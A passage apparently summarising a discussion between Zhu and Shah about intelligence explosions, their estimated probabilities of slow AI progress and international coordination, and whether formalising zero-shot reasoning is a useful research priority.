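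Zhu thought this could happen in an intelligence explosion, in which an AI's improvements to itself make further improvements faster. He suggested that the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking might happen in hours. Shah put the chance of this at about 0% for the first AI with general abilities. Zhu then explained that he meant a later and far more powerful system, and that zero-shot reasoning would probably not be very helpful for the first one. He also accepted that if the first general AI didn't improve itself explosively, people could agree to solve the problem before building one that did, perhaps with the first AI's help, so nobody would need to work on it yet.

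Zhu put the chance of slow progress to very advanced AI at about 20%. Assuming reasonable international coordination on general AI, he put the chance of coordination on intelligence explosions at 50%, or about 80% if progress was much slower. In a separate reply, he also gave an 80% chance that an intelligence explosion would be safe given both coordination and slow progress. He wanted to work on zero-shot reasoning mainly because he thought giving the idea more legitimacy would make coordination more likely. Shah said he would be quite surprised if formalising zero-shot reasoning were the right way to get governments to understand the danger.

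Shah expected progress to be gradual enough that people would have help from very capable AI systems before any explosion. He gave no figure for this, but he put a low probability on having only one chance to make AI safe when he discussed another research agenda in his newsletter. One remaining disagreement he listed with Zhu was how far to trust intuitions about tasks that last more than about 100 years, for which neither of them could point to a record of outcomes.
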